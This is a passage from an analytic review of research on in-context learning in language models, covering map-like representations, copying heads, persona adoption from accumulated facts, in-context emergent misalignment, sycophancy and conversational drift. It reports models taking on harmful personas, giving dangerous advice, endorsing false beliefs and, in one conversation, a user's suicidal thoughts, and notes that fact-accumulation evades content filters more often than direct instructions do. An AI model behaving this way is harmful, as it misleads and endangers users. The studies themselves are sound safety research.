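Long random lists are almost unrelated, so the similarity between any two words, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, starts near 0. After mixing, the lists for "milk" and "plane" each contain a quarter of the other's original list, which raises their similarity to 0.4. "Milk" and "sun", which are diagonal to each other, share two neighbors and have a similarity of 0.1. Opposite corners such as "apple" and "phone" share no neighbors and stay near 0. Similarity therefore falls with distance on the grid, and principal component analysis turns this pattern into a map.

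Individual activations in Llama show the same blending. For instance, when "math" followed "plane", the activation tended to lie between the two words' average positions.

The toy model leaves out most of a real network, though. A real attention head transforms the information it carries, and Llama repeats the process over many heads and layers. Arditi also points out that the mixing can't explain why the grid appears so late. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, so a grid that came only from their mixing should appear early. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the delay, at least in Park and colleagues' experiments, because they averaged over as many walks as there were words. With 16 words and 16 walks, even a window of 50 positions contains about 50 occurrences of each word.

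Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) give a fuller account in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. In their mathematical model, each layer averages a word with its neighbors. Repeated averaging removes sharp differences between adjacent words faster than broad patterns such as left versus right. If each layer kept 90% of a broad pattern and 50% of a sharp difference, ten layers would keep 35% of the first and 0.1% of the second. The remaining broad patterns form the grid. These patterns also explain why the energy falls without reaching zero, since a map with a left and a right side must have some distance between neighbors.

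The theory also implies that each activation at position k is within a constant divided by √k of its final value. This bound halves each time the context quadruples, which could help explain why the grid appears late, but it shrinks smoothly and doesn't predict a kink. Yang and colleagues assume the form of the attention patterns rather than deriving it. The four types of attention in their model account for more than 70% of the attention connections they measured in Llama-3.1-8B. The theory is a plausible explanation for the grid, but nobody has shown that it predicts when the grid becomes visible.

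### Whether the model uses the map

Even if the grid is a byproduct of copying, later layers could still use it. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) tested this by deleting three activation directions that contained most of the grid. Accuracy on the task fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Deleting three random directions left accuracy at 89.7%.

Ransome then combined this with Arditi's method. Removing 32 of the heads Ransome calls copy heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the map directions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing. The effects of the two interventions also added up when Ransome removed only the top two heads. Ransome concluded that copying heads account for most of the accuracy and that the map is a significant part of how they produce it.

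The result shows that the model uses information in the three directions, but this information need not be a map. In Arditi's account, the directions are made of blended word identities, and a copying circuit needs word identities to find earlier occurrences. Deleting these directions could therefore hurt copying directly. Random directions contain little information about the 16 words, so they are a weak control. A better control would be three directions that distinguish the words equally well but don't line up with the grid.

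Ransome also found that the map used similar directions when the words and their positions stayed the same, but barely related ones when the same words moved to new positions. This supports the mixing account, in which a word's activation depends on which words are next to it.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, by Lepori and colleagues, tests whether models can use the map for anything else. The first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters reliably continued the walk with a valid neighbor when it was in their own reply. They did much worse when it was in the user's message, which meant they had to wait a few tokens before answering. The activations matched the hidden graph about equally well in both cases.

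In the second experiment, the walk came before examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two steps below it. The open models got about 40% right on the 4×4 grid and mostly did worse on other layouts. When Lepori and colleagues wrote out each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models in 2025, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations largely "inert", meaning that the model has them but doesn't use them for the new task.

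*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) later qualified this conclusion. It found that examples of the task can enable models to use what they have inferred from the context. Disrupting the internal representation also hurt performance more when the prompt included examples than when it didn't. So a representation that starts as a byproduct may become useful when the prompt demonstrates a task it can help with.

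### Steps that the context never contained

A model that only copies pairs from its context can't produce a pair that never appeared, so withholding pairs tests for copying more directly than the shape of the curve does. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* reports such a test on Gemma-2-27B. Each of 16 hidden locations on a grid had four words, and the walk showed one of them at random on each visit. The experimenters withheld certain pairs of words from neighboring locations. The model still favored these pairs, though less strongly than pairs it had seen.

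This is the best evidence that a model can go beyond repeating exact pairs. But the four words at each location were similar in meaning, such as four animals or four foods, so a model could also succeed by copying more loosely and treating similar words as interchangeable. If the walk had gone from one animal to a food, such a model would predict that food after another animal. Using unrelated words at each location would remove this possibility.

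The same study also inserted a test sequence early in the context to see whether the model relied on copying it. The extra copy made almost no difference. This is weak evidence against copying word pairs, because a walk of about 1,000 words on the study's 36-word grid already includes each possible step eight or nine times on average.

### Two graphs in one context

Kowalyshyn and colleagues used their mixed contexts, made of 100-word stretches from a 4×4 grid and a 16-word ring, to separate inference from copying. The crossover for the grid came later as the ring's share grew. They argue that a copying mechanism couldn't produce this delay because it has no information about the overall structure.

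That argument is too strong. If half of the context comes from the ring, pairs from the grid appear half as often, so a model that copies pairs only after a fixed number of repetitions would also need about twice as much context. Both accounts predict the shift, because relevant evidence accumulates more slowly in a mixed context.

They also treat the grid's lower fitted prior as evidence of inference, because the grid is the more complex graph. They measured complexity as the number of bits needed to list the links. Naming one of 16 words takes 4 bits, and their formula charges 4 bits per link, so the grid's 24 links cost 96 bits and the ring's 16 links cost 64. The prior log-odds are then

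b = b₀ − λC

where b₀ is a baseline, C is the graph's complexity in bits and λ is the penalty for each bit. The fitted λ was positive, as they predicted for a model that infers structures. They expected copying to give a λ near zero.

But a slow copier would also take longer on the grid than on the ring. A walker can cross each link in two directions, so the grid has 48 possible steps and the ring has 32. Seeing each step ten times takes about 480 words on the grid and 320 on the ring. Someone fitting a model to the results could mistake this delay for a prior against complexity.

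The evidence from the model's activations is mixed. When a grid and a ring shared the same words and each supplied half of the context, the two graphs appeared in separate directions of the activations. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would produce a single blend of the two. Running Arditi's toy model on two graphs would be an easy way to check this claim.

Their claim that the geometry and the behavior change together rests on the plots, and one of their measurements doesn't support it. They report that a normalized Dirichlet energy rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with 1,400 words, and present this as part of the growing match between the activations and the ring. By their definition, a lower value means that neighbors are closer together, so the rise indicates slightly worse alignment. The change is also smaller than the ±0.076 reported for the second value.

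They then tested causation with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They made 200 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt from the grid and one from the ring, both ending in the same word. They copied the activation at this last word from the grid run into the ring run and measured how far the predictions moved toward the word's neighbors in the grid, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch. The effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

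The last figure is weak evidence about the mechanism, because Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers. By layer 30 the activation nearly determines the next word, so patching it in would transfer the prediction however the model had produced it. In late layers, patching also favored grid neighbors that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring prompt. But the patched activation came from a long walk on the grid, where those pairs almost certainly had appeared, so it could have contained an answer the model had already copied from that walk.

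Their steering experiment is more informative. They averaged the difference between grid and ring activations over many contexts and added it to the activations in new ring contexts. At the highest strength, this moved the predictions 45% of the way to the grid's, while random directions and directions from shuffled labels had almost no effect. A single direction can't contain a separate answer for every prompt, so the model seems to have a general signal of which graph it is on. The direction had much less effect on specific pairs that the context hadn't shown.

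Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copied transitions and a broader representation of the graph both contribute to each prediction. That is a reasonable reading of all the experiments, but the evidence for copying is stronger. Removing a few copying heads eliminates much of the model's accuracy, whereas copying could also explain most of the evidence for a broader representation.

### What a kink says about the mechanism

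A sharp rise in accuracy doesn't show that a model has inferred a new structure, since a model that only copies can produce the same rise if it needs several repetitions first. A smooth curve wouldn't rule out inference either, because a model that weighs hypotheses about the graph could improve along an S-curve.

When accuracy rises is a better clue to whether the model is copying than how sharply it rises. A model that copies depends on how often it has seen each pair, whereas a model that infers a grid could fill in pairs it has never seen. An experimenter could therefore keep context length fixed and change how often certain pairs appear. If accuracy on each pair rises only after that pair has appeared enough times, copying is enough to explain the result. If accuracy on rare and missing pairs rises at the same time as accuracy on common ones, the model has probably switched to using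 the structure as a whole.

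## How examples in the context change a model's persona

A persona is a coherent character whose traits a model's answers express. A chatbot's usual persona is a helpful assistant. Researchers have filled a model's context with facts or behavior that fit one persona and found that the model's answers changed even on questions the context didn't cover. Copying from the context can't easily explain those changes.

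### Why one character can explain many facts

Suppose the context contains several answers to personal questions, all true of the same historical figure. A model could treat each answer as a separate exception and otherwise remain the assistant, or it could infer that the speaker is that figure. Suppose also that the odds that the speaker is the figure start at one in a million, and that each answer is ten times as likely to come from the figure as from an assistant making another exception. The probability that the speaker is the figure is then 1% after four answers, 50% after six and 99% after eight.

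Once the figure explains the examples better than a list of exceptions does, the model's answers should also change on topics that none of the examples mentioned, because the figure has opinions on many subjects and the list covers only the exceptions. Berczi and colleagues call this advantage of a broad explanation over many narrow ones a Bayesian Occam's razor. They assume that examples and fine-tuning both add to the log-odds of a persona, as examples and steering do in the belief-dynamics formula.

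### Harmless facts about a notorious figure

The main experiment by Berczi and colleagues used facts about Hitler's life, written as questions and answers, with nothing about ethics or politics. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 varying numbers of these facts, then asked five questions about the speaker's identity and five open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, which gave 100 answers of each kind for each number of facts. They used another model to judge whether the identity answers matched Hitler and to score the open-ended answers for alignment, from 0 to 100.

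The share of identity questions that Llama answered as Hitler followed an S-curve, crossing 50% near six facts and coming close to 100% by 15. GPT-4.1 followed a similar curve but levelled off at about 90%. The two-hypothesis formula has no such ceiling, but refusals on a single question could produce one. If GPT-4.1 always answered four of the five questions as Hitler and refused the fifth half the time, the average would be 90%.

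Alignment fell as identity rose, but the size of the drop varied widely. GPT-4.1's lowest score was between 70 and 80. For Llama, the post's summary gives a fall from about 92 to 53, but its results section gives a score of 20 to 30 with 32 facts. The 53 may come from a shorter context. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell only from about 91 to 74, because many of those questions, especially the ones about AI and society, have little to do with Hitler's views.

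Llama's rise covers too few facts to rule out a jump. The curve also pools five questions, and each could have switched abruptly at a different number of facts. Separate curves for each question, preferably from token probabilities, would show whether they did.

Kim, Berczi and Ududec later extended the experiment to nine personas and thirteen models. The rate at which models adopted a persona's identity again followed an S-curve, passing 50% within 3 to 10 facts. Models fully adopted harmless personas with almost no misalignment, but with harmful personas they expressed the persona's characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. Content filters flagged 3% of inputs containing the accumulated facts, compared with 24 to 33% of inputs containing an equivalent direct instruction.

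### Which personas take hold

The number of examples a model needs to adopt a persona varies widely. Berczi and colleagues also tested the Terminator, who is a killer in the film set in 1984 and a protector in the sequel set in 1995. When the context pointed to 1984, GPT-4.1 gave answers fitting the killer about 44% of the time after one example, then levelled off between 70 and 79% with more. Llama, which had adopted the Hitler persona more readily than GPT-4.1, reached about 30% by 32 examples. When the context pointed to 1995, both models gave the killer's answers between 2 and 8% of the time.

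Gradual updating can look like a jump if a single example is informative enough. A rise from 2% to 44% in one example would take 3.7 units of log-odds, roughly the evidence from one observation that is 40 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Only token-by-token measurements within the example could show whether the rise was smooth.

At the other extreme, sets of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no change with up to 90 examples. Fine-tuning on such material can have a larger effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on archaic bird names made a model answer like someone living in the 1800s. Berczi and colleagues infer that examples in the context work only when they point to a coherent character that was common in the training data. That is plausible,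 but the change could also follow an S-curve that rises noticeably only after more than 90 examples. Token probabilities would distinguish the two explanations, because on an S-curve the log-odds of the behavior would rise even while it was still too rare to appear in samples.

Sturgeon and colleagues measured identity in Llama 3.3 70B at ten values of N and averaged the results over ten historical people and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They also had a judge rate how much the answers to open-ended questions reflected the character's worldview. Neither measure rose with one or two facts, values the table omits.

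| Facts in the context | Answers adopting the identity | Worldview score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 6 | 10% | 5 |
| 8 | 15% | 7 |
| 10 | 25% | 13 |
| 15 | 37% | 26 |
| 20 | 47% | 28 |
| 32 | 50% | 30 |

Personas differed widely, although their average looks like a slow climb to a plateau at 50%. The more famous characters reached 80 to 100%, while obscure ones stayed at 0%. The margin of error at 32 facts, about 18 points either way, implies a standard deviation of roughly 35 points across personas. If every persona were at either 0% or 100%, the standard deviation would be about 52 points, so some must have been in between. Ten values of N are enough to draw a rough curve for a single persona, but the average of 15 such curves doesn't show how steep any of them is.

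### Personas that depend on a marker

Berczi and colleagues also mixed facts about Hitler with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers and attached a formatting marker to the facts. The model identified as Hitler almost every time when the final question had the marker, but stayed closer to the usual assistant when the marker was absent. Putting the marker on the assistant answers instead reversed the result.

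This is the clearest case of an abrupt change in these experiments, because the examples stay the same and a few characters of formatting determine which persona the model adopts. It is still compatible with gradual learning, since the model can accumulate evidence about both patterns over many examples before the marker provides strong evidence about which one applies. A plot of unmarked answers against N would miss most of this change.

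### Reversing a persona with contrary examples

If fine-tuning and examples act on the same log-odds, examples should be able to undo what fine-tuning did. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then filled the context with answers typical of an ordinary AI assistant. After two epochs (passes through the data), the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time before the examples were added, and the examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five epochs, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the examples recovered only 14%.

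Berczi and colleagues describe the later checkpoints as having "crystallised", but the contrary examples may have carried just as much weight in those checkpoints as in earlier ones. Suppose the examples subtract three units from the log-odds of identifying as Hitler in both a lightly trained and a heavily trained model. The probability then falls from 71% to 11% in the lightly trained model, but only from 99% to 83% in the heavily trained one. These figures aren't fitted to the results, because the experiment measured recovery in alignment instead of identity, but they show that a fixed amount of evidence can produce a similar contrast. Testing this explanation would require a full curve for each epoch, to see whether heavier training only moves the crossover or also flattens the slope.

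The start of the curves doesn't fit steady accumulation. In the models trained for one or two epochs, identification with Hitler was higher at the first measurements, after four and eight contrary examples, than before any were given. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data and brought the persona back before the content of the answers could counteract it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) supports this explanation. Models whose misalignment seemed to have gone after further training became misaligned again when the test included cues from the original training data, so format can count as evidence for a persona even when the content contradicts it.

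The result was similar for a model trained to adopt the persona only after a marker. Contrary examples with the marker reduced the share of answers in which it identified as Hitler from 60% to 0%. With contrary examples that lacked the marker, the share was 72%, which Berczi and colleagues interpret as a strengthening of the link between marker and persona. The drop to 0% is clear, but the rise to 72% may be noise. If each figure comes from 100 answers, as in the main experiment, the 12-point rise is within the 95% margin of error on the difference, which is about 13 points.

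### Misaligned examples and how the context presents them

Harmful behavior in the context can also spread to unrelated questions. Researchers first observed this in fine-tuning, where they call it emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* attributes emergent misalignment to persona features inside the model. A single persona should behave consistently, but *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports results that cast doubt on this consistency.

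Afonin and colleagues showed in 2025 that narrow misaligned examples in the context can have this effect without any training. They attributed the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritize the context strengthened it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, point out that the prompts in earlier work both exposed the model to harmful text and invited it to continue a pattern of behavior.

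Liu and colleagues tested whether the same bad advice affects a model differently depending on how it is presented. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of bad advice about either money or extreme sports, presented either as examples of how the assistant answers or as excerpts from documents to consult. The wording and order were the same in both cases. They used ten different sets of advice for each topic and asked the model 64 broader questions after each set. The advice made 30.6% of answers misaligned for finance and 32.3% for sports when presented as examples, but fewer than 1% when presented as documents. The gap barely changed when they dropped every question related to money, physical risk, health or crime.

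The text's format alone didn't explain the gap. A question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when the context labelled the answers as bad examples or as other people's cases. Asking the model to continue in the same style raised the misalignment rate for the financial documents from 0% to 68%, but the same request with safe advice produced no misalignment. So the effect required both harmful content and a reason to treat it as behavior to imitate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same pattern.

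Models also differed in whose behavior they continued. When explicitly asked to continue, Gemini did so about equally often whether the advice came from its own earlier replies or from a software tool. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35% of the time for finance and 19% for sports when the advice was in its own replies, but less than 2% of the time when it came from a tool. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no misalignment in a smaller test, but it had only 32 answers per condition and could have missed a rate of up to about 10%.

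Most of these comparisons used eight examples, so they don't show whether the change is gradual or abrupt. One other test varied the number of examples from 2 to 64.

| Examples | Misaligned answers, financial advice | Misaligned answers, false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| 48 | 14.1% | 9.4% |
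| 64 | 7.8% | 12.7% |

For financial advice, the entire rise happened before the first measurement, so we can't tell from the data whether it was gradual. For false beliefs, the rate rose between two and four examples and then stayed roughly level, within a margin of error of about nine points. Seven values of N would be enough to show a slow S-curve, but these changes happened too early for the spacing between values to show their shape. When Liu and colleagues presented the same material as documents, the rate never exceeded 1.6%, so that framing either prevents the change or delays it beyond 64 examples.

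The later fall in the finance column is unlike anything in the persona experiments. Refusals became more common as the context grew, which suggests a third hypothesis besides a normal assistant and a reckless one, namely that someone is trying to manipulate the model. Many examples of terrible advice may be evidence of this. If the manipulation hypothesis starts out less likely than the reckless persona but each example supports it more strongly, the reckless persona would first become more likely and then less likely. However, the test used only one set of examples for each topic. In the main experiment, the gap between the two framings ranged from 11 to 41 points depending on which financial examples the model saw, so the particular examples in the longer prompts might explain part of the fall.

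### Whether the model is only playing a role

One objection to the persona experiments is that the model has identified the person the facts describe and is playing the part it infers the user wants. On this view, the S-curve measures how long the model takes to identify that person, and the model's own values never change. Berczi and colleagues report early signs of this. Some of the model's answers, but not all, show awareness that it is imitating someone.

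They largely accept the objection for personas induced by examples. They reply that role-play is still a form of persona selection, since many models take on the character's behavior as well as its name, and that fine-tuning may differ mainly in whether the model knows it is playing a character. Harmful advice is just as bad for the user if the model is acting, but whether it is acting affects how easily it will drop the role and how far the change will spread.

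The team then developed 30 tests, described in *Personascope* (2026), to measure how deeply a model holds a persona. One score, from 0 to 1, measures how firmly the model maintains the identity, for example when asked to step out of character. Another measures how much more harmful its behavior becomes. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books.

| How GPT-4.1 acquired the persona | Identity | Harmful drift |
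|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Instruction to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All three versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made with examples refused, while the other two offered advice. Models given only examples also tended to drop the role when asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely took on the persona. These results favor the role-play interpretation, at least for GPT-4.1, and show that a model's conduct can change much less than an S-curve in its identity implies. They also suggest that role-play can be harmful, since a plain instruction to stay in character produced the most drift.

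Sturgeon and colleagues looked for a change in what the model represents as true. They trained probes to distinguish true from false statements using the model's activations, then applied them to claims that are false today but that a historical character would have believed. With 32 facts in the context, the probes scored these claims somewhat higher relative to other false claims, but still close to them. On Llama, biographical facts about the wrong characters produced a shift about three quarters as large, so most of the effect didn't depend on the particular persona.

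The low adoption rate for obscure characters could explain only part of the weak effect of examples. Fine-tuning on a character's answers made Llama adopt the identity 98% of the time, but when challenged, it defended the character's false beliefs only 14% of the time. It often retracted the claim while staying in character. Models with emergent misalignment defended their falsehoods 56% of the time, and the probes also showed a larger shift toward truth. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* likewise found that models fine-tuned on insecure code responded differently from ordinary models playing toxic characters. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might measure plausibility instead of belief, but the models' responses to challenges also suggest that emergent misalignment changes beliefs more than adopting a character does.

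The shape of the identity curve can't settle the question, because recognizing a character from clues also depends on accumulating evidence. Internal measures of that evidence have the same limitation. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a model's surprise at text written in a role falls as it reads more of the text, and tentatively interprets this as a Bayesian shift away from the assistant. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) infers a model's belief about the persona from its hidden states as statements accumulate. A model that was only working out which role to play could produce both patterns.

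A better test would track the identity answers, the truth probes, behavior on harmful requests, and whether the model leaves the role when asked, all at the same values of N. If the model is only playing a role, the identity measure should rise while the truth probes stay flat and the model can still leave the role, no matter how many facts are in the context. If enough evidence changes more than the role, the other measures should start to move too, perhaps with a crossover at a much larger N.

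## Drift and settling in long conversations

In the persona experiments, researchers wrote the examples in advance, and most sets pointed to one persona. Conversations can give more mixed evidence, since a user may ask for help with code, talk about a breakup and then go back to the code. The model's replies also become part of the context and affect what the user writes next, so a small shift in the model's behavior can influence later ones.

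### How feedback changes the curve

A one-line rule shows what this feedback can do:

x(t+1) = k·x(t) + u

- x(t) is how far the log-odds of a behavior have moved from their starting value after turn t.
- k is the carry-over, or how much of that shift survives into the next turn through the model's own replies and the user's reactions to them.
- u is the new push that each turn adds.

The table shows the probability of a behavior that starts at log-odds of −6, or 0.25%, and gets a push of 1 every turn.

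| Carry-over k | After 3 turns | After 5 turns | After 10 turns | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 3.6% | 13% | 63% | 98% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 27% | 98% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 8.6% | 81% | 100% | 100% |

If k is 0, none of the shift carries over to the next turn. If k is between 0 and 1, the shift levels off at u/(1−k), which can be high, as the row for 0.9 shows. If k is above 1, the shift keeps growing even after the push stops. With k at 1.2, the probability rises from 35% after four turns to 81% after five. A user would see a jump, although the fifth turn added no more evidence than the others.

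Two experiments offer some evidence about what k depends on. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one model played a user who kept defending a false belief and responded to the target model's latest reply each turn. Within five turns, DeepSeek V4 Pro endorsed the false belief on 50% of the questions, compared with 20% when the user followed a fixed script. The figure was 33% when the simulated user still reacted to replies but could use only the four strategies in the scripts, so some of the difference came from a wider choice of tactics.

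A model's earlier reply helps to preserve a shift. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models whether an action was wrong, then asked again with or without an objection from the user in between. On questions where a model's answers varied, they sometimes planted its less common answer in the earlier turn. When the user didn't object, the model switched to its usual answer only about half as often as it gave that answer when asked afresh, and about 40% as often when the planted answer included a rationale.

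But when the earlier answer was one the model rarely gave, a mild objection returned most models to their usual answer, and the wording of the objection hardly mattered. This pull toward the usual answer lowers k. The effect of objections was also about 40 percentage points larger when the model was nearly undecided on a question than when it always gave the same answer. Any fixed addition to the log-odds produces such a difference, as steering did in the persona experiments.

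### Drift away from the assistant persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured persona drift inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, hermit and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role over the replies that fitted it. These averages varied most along a direction running from fantastical characters to assistant-like ones. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the model's normal replies minus the average for the roles it fully played. A reply's position on this axis measures how close the model is to its default persona.

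Another model then played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. In coding and writing, the average position drifted only slightly and stayed within the assistant's normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, it moved far toward the other end. This happened in all three target models, whether GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2 played the user.

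These curves average over the tokens in each reply and over 100 conversations, so they would look smooth even if each conversation switched at a single turn. Lu and colleagues also show four individual conversations, three of which drifted gradually. In one, a user became convinced they had discovered a theory of machine consciousness, and Qwen moved from cautious answers to uncritical support. In the other two, the model encouraged an emotionally distressed user's isolation, and in one of them it eventually endorsed the user's suicidal thoughts.

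In the fourth conversation, the shift was immediate. The user's first message told Qwen to play a broker of illegal trading tips, and Qwen's activations started far from the assistant end. They moved back as the user asked for ordinary explanations and practical advice. Qwen had consistently given unethical information before this, but it refused the next harmful request in half of the sampled replies. These four conversations were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how common gradual and abrupt shifts are, but they do show that both occur and that a shift can reverse without anyone trying to correct it.

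Lu and colleagues also tested how well the user's latest message predicts the model's position. The message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on the previous position, which would mean a low k. In that case, slow drift in the model's position mostly follows a slow change in what the user writes.

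The regression can't establish this, though. A message about grief is also a sign that the conversation is therapy-like, and an effect that built up over ten such messages would produce the same correlation. Sending the latest message without the earlier conversation would separate the two explanations, because if the position stayed the same, the earlier messages wouldn't matter.

A slide along the axis also doesn't imply an equally gradual rise in harm. When Lu and colleagues followed a role-play turn with a harmful request, the model's position on the axis after the first turn correlated only at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role produced more harmful answers.

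### Changes in stated beliefs and actions

Geng and colleagues measured behavior instead of activations. They asked models for their position on an issue, and separately had them choose an action that implied a position. They repeated both tests after the model had debated another model, read long texts, or done its own web research. The debates were about safety questions and moral dilemmas, while the reading and research were about politics. Each cell gives the percentage of stated positions that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed.

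| Model | Debate | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The debates changed the most answers, but they used different questions from the other two tasks, so having an opponent doesn't fully explain the gap. Research changed fewer stated positions than reading did, probably because the research agents kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts. Some of the smallest figures may be noise, since a nearly undecided model will sometimes change its answer when asked the same question twice.

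Geng and colleagues also varied the length of a one-sided attempt to persuade GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, from 2 to 10 rounds. Stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off, while the change in actions kept growing. If actions start further from their crossover point, the same accumulating evidence would change them later. Both changes were measured as average percentages, so any one answer could still have changed abruptly.

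In the reading task, the models' positions kept changing as the amount of conservative text grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, but with progressive text, any change usually came early. Most of the models already leaned progressive on these questions, so they had less room to move in that direction.

The change also didn't depend on a few persuasive sentences. After Geng and colleagues masked the 200 sentences most closely related to each question, Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of cases with conservative texts. This fits a model that uses a text's overall viewpoint as evidence, much as it infers a persona from scattered facts.

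### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They compared each model's token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation and served as the reference for staying on task. Their measure, KL divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases the more they differ. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. In the other, models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shops and airlines.

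The divergence fluctuated but didn't keep rising in either task. To test for a force that pulls a model back, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + b·D

where D is the current divergence. If b is negative, high values tend to be followed by a fall, and the line predicts no change at D = −a/b, which they call the equilibrium. In every case b was negative.

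However, b can be negative without any feedback. Random variation around a fixed average gives a b of −1, because an unusually high value is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one. Four of the six fitted slopes in the rewriting task lay between −0.96 and −1.25, which puts k in the earlier rule, equal to 1 + b, close to 0. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, b was −2.4, so k would be −1.4. Taken literally, that means the swings would grow every turn instead of settling toward an equilibrium. These slopes are also very uncertain because each conversation had only eight turns.

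The flat curves contradict the idea that a model must move further from the reference with every turn. But the reference, GPT-4.1, received the same conversation, so the divergence would also stay flat if both models drifted in the same way.

Dongre and colleagues also restated the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations. This reduced the average divergence by 6 to 12%, and ratings from another model rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. The reminders had a less consistent effect in the rewriting task, where they lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the 70B model from 14.8 to 15.7. In some of the customer conversations, the divergence fell right after a reminder and then rose again. A single reminder would have that effect if it changed u for one turn while later messages kept pushing the divergence up.

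### Where debates between models end up

When two models talk to each other, no human brings in new topics, so feedback should matter more. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between copies of the same model and others between different models. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then tracked how these lists changed.

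Copies of the same model started close to other models but moved toward a region typical of their own model. They reached similar regions in three repeated runs, and also when neither copy had an assigned side. Ko and Geiping support this with a separation score that compares the distance between two models' final replies with the spread among one model's final replies. They treat any score above 1 as separation, but the score exceeds 1 whenever the other model's replies vary at all, and two completely overlapping groups with equal spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2, so the repeated runs are better evidence than the score.

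In debates between different models, the final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated itself. Part of that closeness may arise because two replies in the same conversation respond to the same points. Changes in style are more convincing evidence of influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too. Haiku moved the least toward its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano moved the most.

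In debates without assigned sides, each model's stance settled at its own level. With assigned sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral, some GPT models assigned to argue against a proposal came to support it, and Grok 4.1 held its position. The debates therefore didn't simply make opinions more extreme, and the differences between models suggest that k and u depend on which models are in the conversation as well as on its length.

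Ko and Geiping also describe a stronger case of amplification, which Anthropic reported in 2025. In more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges made up mostly of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied in a slightly more positive tone than the other had used. That corresponds to a k above 1 at first, and the growth stops once the tone can't become more extreme.

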